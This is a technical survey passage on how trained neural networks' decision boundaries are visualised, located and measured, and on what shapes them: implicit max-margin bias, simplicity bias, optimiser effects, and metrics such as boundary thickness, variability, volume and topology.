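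SplineCam, a method by Humayun and colleagues, applies this idea to a polygon on a two-dimensional slice. The first layer's switching lines cut the polygon into pieces. Within each piece, the second layer's switching lines are also straight and cut it further, and so on through the remaining layers. In the final pieces, the method draws the line where the score is zero. The method doesn't sample points, so it can't miss parts of the boundary that would fall between samples.

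The amount of computation grows with the number of pieces. On one slice through the space of handwritten digits, a fully connected network had 318 pieces and a convolutional network with fewer weights had 8,814. For VGG16, an image network with 138 million weights, finding about 1,000 pieces took around seven minutes. The method requires piecewise-linear activation functions, so it cannot treat networks with smooth ones exactly. The VGG results are exact only for a modified network with some pooling layers replaced.

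Extending the calculation from a slice to the whole input space is rarely feasible. Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that a linear piece of a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs has at most 2d neighbours on average. This bound is 4 on a plane and 6,144 with 3,072 inputs. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that even counting the pieces of a network with one hidden layer is intractable in general, under standard assumptions about computation.

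### Curved maps and other slices

A plane through three images leaves out the rest of the dataset. Decision boundary maps are meant to show the whole dataset in one picture. A projection method first places every training example on a page, with similar examples close together. A separate network learns to turn positions on the page back into inputs. The software then generates an input for each pixel, runs the classifier on it and colours the pixel by the predicted class.

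Errors in the projection can look like faults in the classifier. In *ShapDBM*, Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) mapped a network that labelled photographs of house-number digits with 95.3% accuracy. A standard map placed only 25.3% of the examples in a region of the class the network predicted. Most of the many small islands on that map came from the mapping. When the researchers arranged examples by how much each image pixel contributed to the network's output, instead of by the pixel values, the figure rose to 85.4% and the regions became much more compact. On a set of photographs in four classes, however, both kinds of map placed fewer than half the examples in a region of the predicted class, although the network was 89.9% accurate.

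Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *LCIP* that even a faithful map shows only where boundaries cross one fixed, curved surface in the input space, because the second network places every point of the map on that surface. Their method lets users pull the surface toward chosen examples to see other parts of the input space.

A slice can also focus on one image. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses a plane with one axis along the direction in which a small change raises the network's error fastest, and the other at right angles. Querying a 41 by 41 grid around the image takes 1,681 predictions. Such a plane is more likely to contain a nearby boundary than a plane through two other photographs, so it is useful for finding weaknesses but a poor guide to how far away the boundary is in most directions.

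### Searching for the nearest boundary point

One can find a single boundary point without a picture by taking two inputs with different predicted classes and repeatedly halving the line between them, keeping the half whose ends still have different predicted classes. This always finds a crossing, but the line may cross the boundary elsewhere too, and none of these crossings needs to be the closest boundary point to either input.

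Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, search for the closest point directly. For an image x in class i and another class j, they look for the point z that minimises

‖z − x‖ subject to f_i(z) = f_j(z), with no other class scoring higher

They tested the method on a 12-layer network that distinguished ships from planes. The shortcut that takes the least computation estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the scores by its slope at the image, as if the boundary were flat. For images very close to the boundary, this gave about half the distance that the full search found, and for some images farther away, a twentieth or less. Moving in the direction of the slope until the class changed gave distances that averaged 1.06 times those from the full search, but for 7% of the images, this path left the range of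 valid images before it reached a boundary.

A common way to find adversarial examples is to search for the most damaging change within a chosen maximum distance of an image. For one image, with a maximum of 0.5, this search found an adversarial example 0.494 away, although the boundary was only 0.178 away. For another image, the closest known boundary point was 2.14 away, so a search within 0.5 would have found nothing.

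Yousefzadeh and O'Leary could not guarantee that their own points were the closest, because the search can stop at a point that is closer than those around it but not the closest overall. Different algorithms almost always agreed, but for fewer than 5% of images some found a closer point. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Frontiers* that every such search gives an upper limit on the margin. If a search finds a crossing at distance 2, the margin is at most 2, but a search that finds no crossing at that distance does not prove that the margin is larger. They therefore run several attacks on each image and keep the shortest distance.

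A limit on how fast the score can change guarantees a minimum distance to the boundary. If a two-class score changes by at most K per unit of distance, an input with score s is at least |s|/K from the boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary use such a limit to decide how finely to sample a line between two images.

### What happens outside the slice

Two patches of a class that join within a slice belong to the same decision region, but patches that appear separate may still join outside the slice, as the four corners did outside the square window.

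Fawzi and colleagues found examples of this in an ImageNet classifier. One straight line between two photographs of the same predicted class crossed four other regions, yet a bent path between them stayed inside the class. To find a path, they first tried the straight line. If it left the class, they moved its midpoint to a nearby input inside the class, then repeated the procedure on each half. They tested 1,000 pairs in each of three settings, including pairs in which one input was random noise altered to receive the right label. They found a path every time, but checked each one only at sampled points.

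Somepalli and colleagues counted fragments on planes, so the peak in their count at width 10 shows that the boundary crossed those planes in a more complicated way, not that the classes had split into more decision regions.

Paths within a region don't show whether it has holes. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, joined four images of the same predicted class in a loop and tried to fill it with a surface that stayed inside the class. A loop around a hole that runs through the region can't be filled this way, just as a rubber band around a post can't shrink to a point. The method divides the surface into smaller and smaller patches and moves any corner that the classifier assigns to a different class. It filled all 6,000 loops, 1,000 in each of six ImageNet classifiers.

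To check that the method could detect a hole, the researchers ran it on an artificial region with a known one. It left the loop unfilled when the hole's radius was at least as large as the resolution, which was half a grey level per pixel, but filled the loop when the radius was half the resolution or less. The ImageNet result also covers only one loop per class in each classifier, in a space with 150,528 dimensions, so it is evidence against large, common holes but provides little evidence about small or rare ones.

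## What decides which boundary a network learns?

The vertical and tilted lines from the earlier example fit the labels equally well, but a learning method returns only one boundary. Its inductive bias makes it favour one solution among the many that fit. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) defines inductive bias as the assumptions an algorithm uses to generalise from a limited set of examples. Most of these assumptions are side effects of how people build and train networks.

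Some of the bias exists before training. The activation function and the width affect which shapes a boundary can take, as the loops around a disc showed. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that ReLU networks with random, untrained weights tend to compute simple functions, and that deeper networks depend more on shortcuts (superficial rules that happen to fit the training data). Training adds further biases through the size of the initial weights, the optimiser (the rule for updating weights), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the number of training steps.

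### The maximum-margin result

Researchers understand these biases best for a linear classifier trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers a loss fastest. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a score s, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)), which keeps shrinking as a score with the correct sign moves further from zero. If a line separates the classes, scaling up the weights that define it always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit, but the boundary depends only on their direction.

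Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to that of the support vector machine (SVM), the linear classifier with the largest margin. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y(ŵ·x) ≥ 1 for every training point, and ρ(t) grows too slowly to affect the final direction.

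This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. If two correctly classified points have scores of 2 and 3, the first has about 2.5 times as much influence on the next step. Once the weights are ten times larger, the scores are 20 and 30 and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the points nearest the boundary, called support vectors, affect its direction. For training points that fill the two rectangles, gradient descent therefore approaches the vertical line, which has a much wider margin than the tilted one. It does so from any starting weights, even though the loss contains no term for the margin.

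The theorem requires linearly separable data, a smooth loss with an exponential tail, a small enough step size and a score without the constant b. It also covers a score with b if b is treated as the weight of an extra feature fixed at 1, but b is then kept small along with the other weights, so the limit generally differs from the usual SVM. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) shows that exponential tails give the best rate of convergence to the largest margin.

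Even that rate is very slow. The angle between the current direction and the final one typically shrinks as 1/log t, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Training loss falls much faster, as 1/t, and can appear to have converged while the boundary is still moving. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, although their theorem does not cover such networks. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the data, training error fell only from 0.07% to zero, and validation error, measured on held-out images, fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. Validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because larger weights increase the loss on images the network still misclassifies.

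Weight decay stops this growth. With a vanishingly small penalty, the solution still points in the maximum-margin direction. With a larger penalty, points farther from the boundary keep some influence, and the result is generally not the maximum-margin line.

### A large margin in the wrong space

A network's last layer is a linear classifier of hidden activities, so the theorem might apply there. Li and colleagues argue that it does whenever the training loss goes to zero, so the last layer's direction converges to that of an SVM trained on the activities of the last hidden layer. In their experiments, the two directions nearly matched on five simulated datasets with two features and on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

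The proof is weaker evidence than the plots because Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies to a last layer whose inputs have stopped changing, whereas in a real network the hidden layers learn at the same time. Li and colleagues reply that the variation in the hidden layers is bounded after long training, but this is a weaker condition than the theorem requires.

Even where the result holds, it concerns distance between hidden activities rather than between inputs. Suppose the classes lie at x₁ = −0.01 and x₁ = 0.01, and the hidden layer multiplies x₁ by 100. The last layer then has a margin of 1, but the margin in the input space is still 0.01. As with the limit on scores described earlier, if the activities change at a rate of at most K, a last-layer margin of m guarantees an input margin of only m/K, and K can be large. The theorem describes the last layer's flat boundary but not how the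 earlier layers arrange the inputs, including which features they use.

### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested which features networks use when several would work. They built datasets from two kinds of feature. A linear feature places one class between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so a single threshold separates them. A five-slab feature alternates the classes in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. The researchers measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a boundary needs to classify the data perfectly using only that feature.

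Their main dataset had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each sufficient for 100% accuracy. To find out which ones a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across the examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab features together left it essentially unchanged. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. When the researchers removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so neither limited capacity nor lack of data explains why the networks had ignored the slabs.

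The effect also appeared in a toy task with two features, one linear and one with seven slabs. The network's boundary was essentially a straight line that did not depend on the slab feature.

This simplicity reduces the margin. In the 50-feature dataset, points from opposite classes differ by at least 0.2 in every feature, so they are at least 0.2 × √50 ≈ 1.41 apart. A boundary midway between the classes would have a margin of at least 0.71. A boundary that uses only the linear feature cannot have a margin much above 0.1, since points lie close to −0.1 and 0.1 on either side. Shah and colleagues confirmed the weakness by searching for a single change that would make a network misclassify most inputs. For this dataset, 99.6% of the change was along the linear feature.

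The bias can also lower test accuracy. In another dataset, the linear feature was noisy and could predict only 95% of labels, while 49 seven-slab features could each predict all of them. For six sizes of network, the researchers tried 180 combinations of training settings and kept the best. All six networks used only the noisy feature and scored about 94% to 95% on the test set.

In an image version called MNIST-CIFAR, each image in one class is a handwritten 0 stacked on a photograph of a car, and each image in the other is a handwritten 1 stacked on a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

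One explanation is that once the simple feature produces large correct scores, little gradient remains for learning other features. With the logistic loss, an example's influence on the weights is scaled by 1/(1 + e^(ys)), where s is the network's score and y is the label, either 1 or -1. This factor is 0.5 at a score of zero and 0.007 at a correct score of 5. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses this mechanism to explain why networks trained on textures often learn from a few low-frequency components of an image, which vary slowly across it, even though the many high-frequency components predict the label better.

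In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose instead that networks learn the features an efficient compressor would select, which minimize the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections it needs. Suppose a simple rule takes 10 bits to describe and is wrong 5% of the time, while a complex rule takes 500 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the simple rule takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the complex rule gives a shorter total after roughly 1,700 examples. More data can therefore rule out a shortcut, and Marty and colleagues found that networks followed the predicted sequence of features on a partly synthetic benchmark. The noisy dataset is difficult for this account to explain, since Shah and colleagues' networks still relied on the less accurate feature after training on 40,000 examples.

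### Attempts to correct it

An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, helps only if the networks make different errors. Shah and colleagues trained networks on a dataset where every feature had five slabs, so all were equally simple. Networks with different seeds relied on different features, and ensembles of five and ten networks raised accuracy from about 75% by roughly 15% and 20%, respectively. When the dataset instead had one noisy linear feature and many clean slab features, every network relied on the linear one and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of up to ten networks stayed at 75%.

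Adversarial training, which trains a network on examples altered by the most damaging small changes, also failed. The researchers used ten five-slab features with narrow gaps between the bands and ten seven-slab features with wide gaps. The best margin was 0.62 with all 20 features and 0.30 with the five-slab features alone. Networks learned to withstand changes of up to 0.25 using only the five-slab features. For changes of 0.30 or more, they would have needed the seven-slab features too, but training produced classifiers no better than chance.

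On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from about zero to at least 98%, but Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the vehicles. Their table lists an accuracy of about 50% after shuffling the vehicle half of each image, which would mean the networks relied on the vehicles. That figure matches what they found elsewhere when shuffling the digits, so the table's label is probably wrong.

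Other methods have had more success. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) trained one network, removed the input directions it relied on, and trained a second network on what remained. On a two-class set of photographs, when two networks were trained independently, about 96% of the errors made by the more accurate one were also made by the other. With the new method, the overlap fell to 79%. All of these networks used features from the same frozen ResNet-50, which probably made the independent pair more alike. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a spectral method, which treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features, produced networks that did use the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR.

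### Why wide networks can still draw simple boundaries

Morwani and colleagues proved that simplicity bias can also occur in data without slabs. Their theorem covers data in which one feature separates the classes linearly with a wide enough gap, the others cannot, and the features are independent within each class. Under some technical conditions, if training an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer converges, its final score depends only on the linear feature, even when many other features could have helped.

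The proof relies on a result that training maximises a margin, defined as the lowest correct score on the training data when the network's weights have a fixed total size. Shah and colleagues found small margins of a different kind, measured as the distance from the data to the boundary. Under the theorem's conditions, a network maximises the first margin by using the linear feature alone, even if using more features would put the boundary farther from the data.

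Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied a case where no straight line works. Their version of XOR has one class clustered at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the other at (0, 1) and (0, −1). They proved that, when the initial weights are very small, the hidden units with the most influence soon line up with a few directions set by the data, and that adding units does not add directions. For XOR there are four, one per cluster. In a simulation with 4,096 hidden units, nearly all ended up pointing in one of them. Four equally strong groups of this kind compute a score proportional to

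|x₁| − |x₂|

so the boundary consists of the two diagonals, the same as for a network with four units. The proof that this arrangement lasts to the end of training assumes that a four-unit network converges to it, which the researchers checked by simulation.

The size of a network's initial weights affects its internal structure more clearly than it affects which feature the network uses. Small initial weights let hidden units change direction substantially during training, while large ones leave them almost where they started. Morwani and colleagues found that networks depended on only a few directions in the input in both cases. The first-layer weights also collapsed onto a few directions when the initial weights were small, but remained spread over many when they were large. Shah and colleagues scaled the initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 10 without changing which feature their networks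 used. Starting from a network already trained on the slabs did reduce reliance on the linear feature.

Long training can make the bias stronger. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, then retrained only its last layer to recognise the photographs in images where the digits no longer matched them. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, and in one set-up it was 8 percentage points lower when the hidden layers had been trained for 256 passes through the data instead of 64. The hidden layers had lost usable information about the photographs during the extra training.

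### The optimiser can bend the boundary

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, a popular alternative, divides each change by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so a weak but steady signal can count as much as a strong one. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam separated a simple dataset perfectly but had not reached the maximum-margin line after two million passes.

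Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared gradient descent and Adam on a toy task with three round clusters. One class has two clusters, centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the other has one, centred at (−0.375, 0). The best boundary is close to x₁ = −|x₂|/2, a line bent around the single cluster. Gradient descent learned the straight line x₁ = 0. For a simplified Adam without momentum, the theory gives x₁ = −|x₂|/3 in a very wide network. The shortest distance from a cluster centre to the boundary is 0.225 for gradient descent, 0.31 for simplified Adam and 0.34 for the best boundary.

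In an experiment with 5,000 examples and broader clusters, training with Adam again produced a bent boundary and gradient descent a straight one, but test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher with Adam.

The gap between SGD and Adam widened when the test data changed. Vasudeva and colleagues added a coloured patch to handwritten digits, with the colour matching the class during training, and swapped the colours for testing. The network trained with SGD scored 66.6% and the one trained with Adam scored 86%. They also used a version of MNIST-CIFAR, which pairs digits with pictures of vehicles, where the digit matched the label 95% of the time. With the digits blacked out, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images was 1.7% for SGD and 20.6% for Adam. After the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data and restored the digits, these figures rose to 71% and 85%.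 Even the SGD network's hidden layers therefore carried information about the vehicles that its original boundary hardly used.

These results conflict with those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored the slabs whether trained with SGD, Adam or a related method, and with all four activation functions tested. Neither dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, nor weight decay helped. The conflict may arise because Shah and colleagues randomly rotated their synthetic data. Adam scales each weight's update separately, so its behaviour can depend on whether useful features line up with the input axes. Adam reduces simplicity bias on some tasks but not all.

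The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects the boundary. *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (Yao, 2022) plots activities in the last hidden layer of VGG19, a convolutional network, for CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs. A very small learning rate separated the training images cleanly but left each class widely spread, and many test images fell on or across the boundary. A rate that started high and decayed gave tighter clusters and better test accuracy. Yao also describes a complex boundary that becomes almost straight late in training. However, the last layer's boundary is always flat in the full space of activities, so the plots are better evidence that the classes move apart than that the boundary straightens.

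All these findings concern training by gradients; other routes, such as open-ended evolution, can have different biases.

### Networks learn examples in a similar order

Although many boundaries fit the data, networks trained separately on standard datasets mostly reach theirs by similar paths. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and recorded, after each pass through the training data, what share of the copies classified each image correctly. Nearly all the copies were right about some images, and nearly all were wrong about the rest. As training continued, images moved from the second group to the first. If the copies had learned independently, most images would have had a share close to the average accuracy.

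The share of networks that classify an image correctly, averaged over all passes through the training data, shows how early networks learn that image. These averages had a correlation of 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50 copies, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and much less accurate network. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. On a smaller dataset, ordinary networks also began with the images that purely linear networks could classify, which fits a bias toward simple solutions.

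The order in which examples are learned depends on the learner as well as the images. AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in an order that correlated only 0.35 with the networks' order. Networks don't always share an order either. The shared order disappeared when Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels, and when the task was to separate two heavily overlapping clouds of points. Networks trained on artificial striped patches in 12 overlapping classes reached similar accuracy but seemed to learn the examples in different orders. Toy tasks may therefore exaggerate how much networks differ on photographs.

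Networks that agree on photographs can still have different boundaries elsewhere. The ResNet-50 copies agreed more often than chance on every kind of image tested, including random noise, but they agreed less as the images became less like the training data.

### Accidents of the seed and systematic differences

The seed matters most when training favours several solutions equally. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, networks with different seeds relied on different features when every feature had five slabs, but on the same feature when one was simpler. The seed should therefore have more influence on images that are hard for networks to classify and in regions far from the data. This fits the earlier results on churn and pixelated photographs.

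Other differences recur from seed to seed. They include the preference for a linear feature over slabs, the straight line that gradient descent draws between the three clusters and the bent one that Adam draws, and many of the differences between kinds of network described earlier. Retraining with new seeds can expose the accidental differences, but not a bias that every copy shares, such as ignoring the same useful feature. Finding a shared bias requires changing the data, the optimiser or the network's design.

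## Which numbers describe a boundary's shape, and do they add anything to accuracy?

A plot is enough to compare two boundaries on a toy task, but comparing dozens of image networks trained with different data, optimisers or designs requires a numerical measure. Researchers have proposed several, and most have checked whether their measures rise or fall with test accuracy. A measure that does can be useful when labelled test data are scarce. But if it always ranks networks in the same order as accuracy, someone who already knows the accuracy learns nothing from it. To add information, a measure has to differ between networks of equal accuracy, and the difference has to predict something else, such as accuracy on altered images.

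### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measure how far an input has to move for a network's confidence to change by a set amount. They take a training image x that the network assigns to class i and alter it into an adversarial example x′ that targets another class j. Let g be the probability the network gives class i minus the probability it gives class j. Thickness is the average length of the part of the line from x to x′ where g lies between two chosen values, α and β:

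thickness = average of ‖x − x′‖ × (share of the line where α < g < β)

Yang and colleagues usually set α to 0 and β to 0.75. The band then starts where the two probabilities tie and ends where class i leads by 75 percentage points. They evaluated the network at 128 points on each line and averaged over 320 lines.

A logistic classifier gives a simple example. It turns a score s = w·x + b into the probabilities 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and 1/(1 + e^s). These differ by 0.75 when they are 0.875 and 0.125, which happens at s = ln 7, or about 1.95. The score changes by ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so

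thickness = ln 7 / ‖w‖

When w has length 1, the band is 1.95 units wide. Multiplying w and b by ten shrinks it to 0.195 without moving the boundary or changing any margin. Thickness therefore also measures how steeply confidence changes at the boundary. On separable data, training keeps enlarging a linear classifier's weights unless weight decay stops it, so a thin boundary may only be a sign of large weights.

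On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues compared training without weight decay, training with it, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions. Boundaries were thinnest without weight decay and thickest with mixup. Accuracy on images with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise and blur, rose in the same order for all the networks tested. When the researchers varied five settings in adversarial training, thicker boundaries went with higher accuracy on adversarial test images and a smaller gap between training and test accuracy on such images.

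The average margin did not separate the more robust networks from the less robust ones. Yang and colleagues approximated it by the distance to the boundary in the direction of an attack, which amounts to measuring thickness with β set to 1. Thickness abruptly stopped distinguishing the networks as they raised β from 0.9 to 1. How confidence changes near the boundary therefore seems more informative than how far away the boundary is. However, a better search for the nearest boundary point might have made the margin more informative.

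Thickness can also fail to reflect repeated crossings. If a network's confidence swings from one class to the other and back several times along a line, the total length inside the band can stay the same while the network becomes easier to fool. Yang and colleagues measured thickness in the direction of adversarial examples partly for this reason, since attacks tend to find a nearby crossing.

### A complexity score from boundary points

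Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, score the boundary by how its points spread out. They draw lines between training examples from opposite classes and find a point on each line where the network's two probabilities are about equal. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these points vary and the variance along each. If pₖ is direction k's share of the total variance and n is the number of features, the score is

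complexity = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log n

The score is 0 if all the points lie on one straight line and 1 if they vary equally in every direction. In two dimensions, a straight boundary scores 0 and a circle scores 1. A circle covered in small zigzags also scores about 1, so Guan and Loew usually compute the score for small groups of neighbouring boundary points and average the results.

Averaging does not fix the score's other problems. A flat boundary in three dimensions, with points spread evenly across it, has variance shares of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so it scores log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. In 30 dimensions, a flat boundary can score 0.99. The score also depends on the units. Measuring one axis of the circle in millimetres instead of centimetres stretches the circle tenfold along that axis and lowers its score from 1 to 0.08, although the classifier labels every point as before.

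Guan and Loew first compared two networks on a toy task with two well-separated clusters. A network with 5 adjustable weights drew a straight boundary, and one with 927 drew a curved boundary, which received a higher score. Both networks had 100% training accuracy, but there was no test set, so the experiment could not show whether the extra curvature reduced accuracy on new data.

On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, two networks both had training accuracy above 99%. The one with 97.0% test accuracy had an average score of 0.087, and the one with 92.1% had a score of 0.113. Three networks trained to distinguish cats from dogs had test accuracies of 73.0%, 62.6% and 58.3%, with scores of 0.850, 0.877 and 0.887. In both sets, networks with lower scores had higher test accuracy, and the scores were computed using only training data. The reported p-values are all close to zero, but they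 come from thousands of scores within each network. They show that these particular networks have different scores. With only five networks, all of different designs, this is weak evidence that the score predicts accuracy in general.

### Disagreement between training runs

In *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, Lei, He and colleagues (2022) measure how much the boundary moves when they retrain a network with a different seed. Their measure, variability, is the average churn between two training runs, so it is closely related to the reproducibility score on planes between photographs. They estimate it on 100,000 images from a generative model.

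Lei and colleagues trained 50 network designs of varying width and depth, each five times. Designs with lower variability had higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation above 0.9 in magnitude. Variability also tracked test error during training, as the training set grew, and when 20% of the training labels were wrong.

Part of this relationship is arithmetic. In a task with two classes, suppose a share p of training runs mislabel an input. Two runs picked at random then disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging over inputs shows that variability V can be at most 2e(1 − e), where e is the average error rate. Networks with an error rate of 5% can have a variability of at most 9.5%, so accurate networks have to agree. For error rates up to 50%, rearranging gives the lower bound that Lei and colleagues prove:

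e ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2V)) / 2

If V is 18%, the average error rate is at least 10%. V gives no upper bound on the error rate, because the runs can all make the same wrong prediction.

Low variability and robustness do not always go together. Lei and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered test accuracy and raised variability, so favouring networks with low variability would have ranked those trained to be robust lower. Thickness behaved differently in one comparison. Yang and colleagues found thicker boundaries after adversarial training than after normal training, measured on images with highly saturated colours.

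### The volume of the boundary

Two inputs with the same margin can differ in how easily noise changes their predicted labels. Suppose one input has a flat boundary at distance 1 on one side, and another has one at that distance on both sides. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 pushes the first across a boundary about 16% of the time and the second about 32%. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) gives similar examples to show that distance to the boundary alone does not determine robustness. A measure of how much boundary surrounds the data could capture this difference.

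Burfitt and colleagues estimate this amount by sampling. They imagine a thin tube around the boundary that contains every input within a distance ε of it. A formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 implies that, for small ε,

volume of tube ≈ 2ε × area of boundary

In two dimensions, a boundary's "area" is its length. If a straight boundary of length 1 crosses a square whose sides are also 1, about 2% of random points in the square lie within 0.01 of it. For a winding boundary twice as long, the share is about 4%, as long as its bends are not too tight. The same sampling works with thousands of features, and the number of samples needed for a given error does not depend on the dimension. Burfitt and colleagues drew 100,000 points for each measurement and used a fast adversarial attack to check whether the label changed within a distance ε of each point. The attack can miss a nearby boundary,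 so the result tends to be too low. In principle, the volume depends only on predicted labels, so unlike thickness it does not change when all the scores are multiplied by ten.

They measured volume around the training images and around boundary points halfway between the classes, which they found by searching along lines that join images from opposite classes. To change test accuracy, they varied the dropout rate in the last hidden layer from 0 to 0.5 and trained ten networks at each rate. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures.

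For convolutional networks, the volume around the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. On MNIST with Adam, for example, this volume was lowest at a rate of 0.3, and accuracy was highest at about 0.4. The volume between the classes generally rose with dropout, even while accuracy was improving. Only the measurements around the training images fit the claim in the paper's abstract that volume is inversely proportional to accuracy for convolutional networks, and they fit it only roughly.

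The relation was less stable for fully connected networks. On MNIST, the volume around the training images was again smallest near the best dropout rate. On Fashion-MNIST, that volume kept falling as dropout increased, and accuracy peaked where the volume between the classes was largest. On CIFAR-10, accuracy had three small peaks, near three low points in the volume between the classes. Burfitt and colleagues conclude that the best accuracy tends to occur near a peak or trough in one of the two volumes. Such a match is easy to find with two noisy curves, and it would not let anyone predict whether a large or a small volume goes with the best accuracy.

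### Pieces and holes

Topological measures count features of a shape that survive stretching and bending, so they ignore size and curvature. *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020) defines the Betti numbers used for this. The zeroth is the number of separate pieces of a shape, and the others are the numbers of holes of each dimension. A circular boundary has one piece and one hole, and making it lumpy changes neither number. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) gives an example in which outliers in the training data produce an extra piece of one decision region and odd bulges in two others. The usual topological methods detect the extra piece but not the bulges.

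Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody (2018), in *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection*, estimate the number of pieces and loops in a boundary from labelled points. They link each point to nearby points of the other class, then link points of the same class that share such a neighbour. The linked points form a rough skeleton of the boundary, and a program can count its pieces and loops. The counts depend on the distance within which points are treated as nearby, so the researchers repeat the procedure over a range of distances and add up the results. On an artificial dataset whose boundary consisted of 25 circles of different sizes, the method found all 25 loops.

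They then trained a network for each of the 45 pairs of digits in MNIST and computed its complexity from the labels it gave to test images. The task of telling 0 from 4 had a complexity of 479. A network trained to tell 0 from 9 had a similar complexity, 525, and scored 96.08% at telling 0 from 4. A network trained on 0 and 5 had a complexity of 1,058 and scored 63.41% on the same task. But handwritten 9s look like 4s, which could explain the difference without topology. Across all the tasks and three datasets, networks did better on average when their complexity was close to that of the data. The advantage came from avoiding networks that were too complex. Among networks simpler than the data, a close match made no difference or was slightly worse.

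This method cannot detect most differences between equally accurate networks, because it uses only the labels at test points. The vertical and tilted lines from the earlier example assign the same labels to the test points, so they have the same measured complexity. If a network labels every test image correctly, its measured complexity equals that of the data. The MNIST networks averaged 99.61% accuracy, and their published loop counts match those of the data for all 45 pairs.

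Swaminathan and Akgün examine inputs between the images, but the loops they could fill in six ImageNet classifiers revealed no holes, so the number of holes did not distinguish the classifiers. The work needed to fill a loop, measured by the number of patches in the final surface, did vary. Across eight checkpoints from two training runs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the number of patches had a rank correlation of only −0.31 with test accuracy. It also depends heavily on which loops the researchers choose. The number varied about thirtyfold or more between loops within a typical class, and in about one class in five, visiting the same four images in a different order changed whether the first attempt at a surface succeeded.

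### Is a smoother boundary better?

Guan and Loew expected simpler boundaries to generalise better, by Occam's razor, and Burfitt and colleagues expected smaller boundaries to do so too. Both expectations are about networks that already fit the data. A simple boundary may be wrong for a task whose true boundary is intricate.

In a two-spirals task where the spirals reach a radius of 6, a boundary that runs midway between them is about 113 long. A straight line across the same disc is only 12 long, but it labels only about half the points correctly. Even among boundaries that separate the spirals perfectly, the shortest is not the best, because shortening the boundary eventually presses it against the data points, where its margin is zero.

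A simpler boundary can also be less robust than an intricate one that solves the same task. Yang and colleagues arranged points in a nine-by-nine chessboard of small squares, with gaps of 0.6 between squares, and added noise in 98 further dimensions. A network learned the chessboard pattern. The researchers then shifted each square by 0.05 along a third dimension, which opened a narrow gap between the classes. The network now used this gap, which made its boundary simpler but easier to attack. A boundary midway between the squares has a margin of 0.3, several times the size of the shift. As the shift grew from 0.01 to 0.08, the network switched abruptly from the intricate boundary to the simple one.

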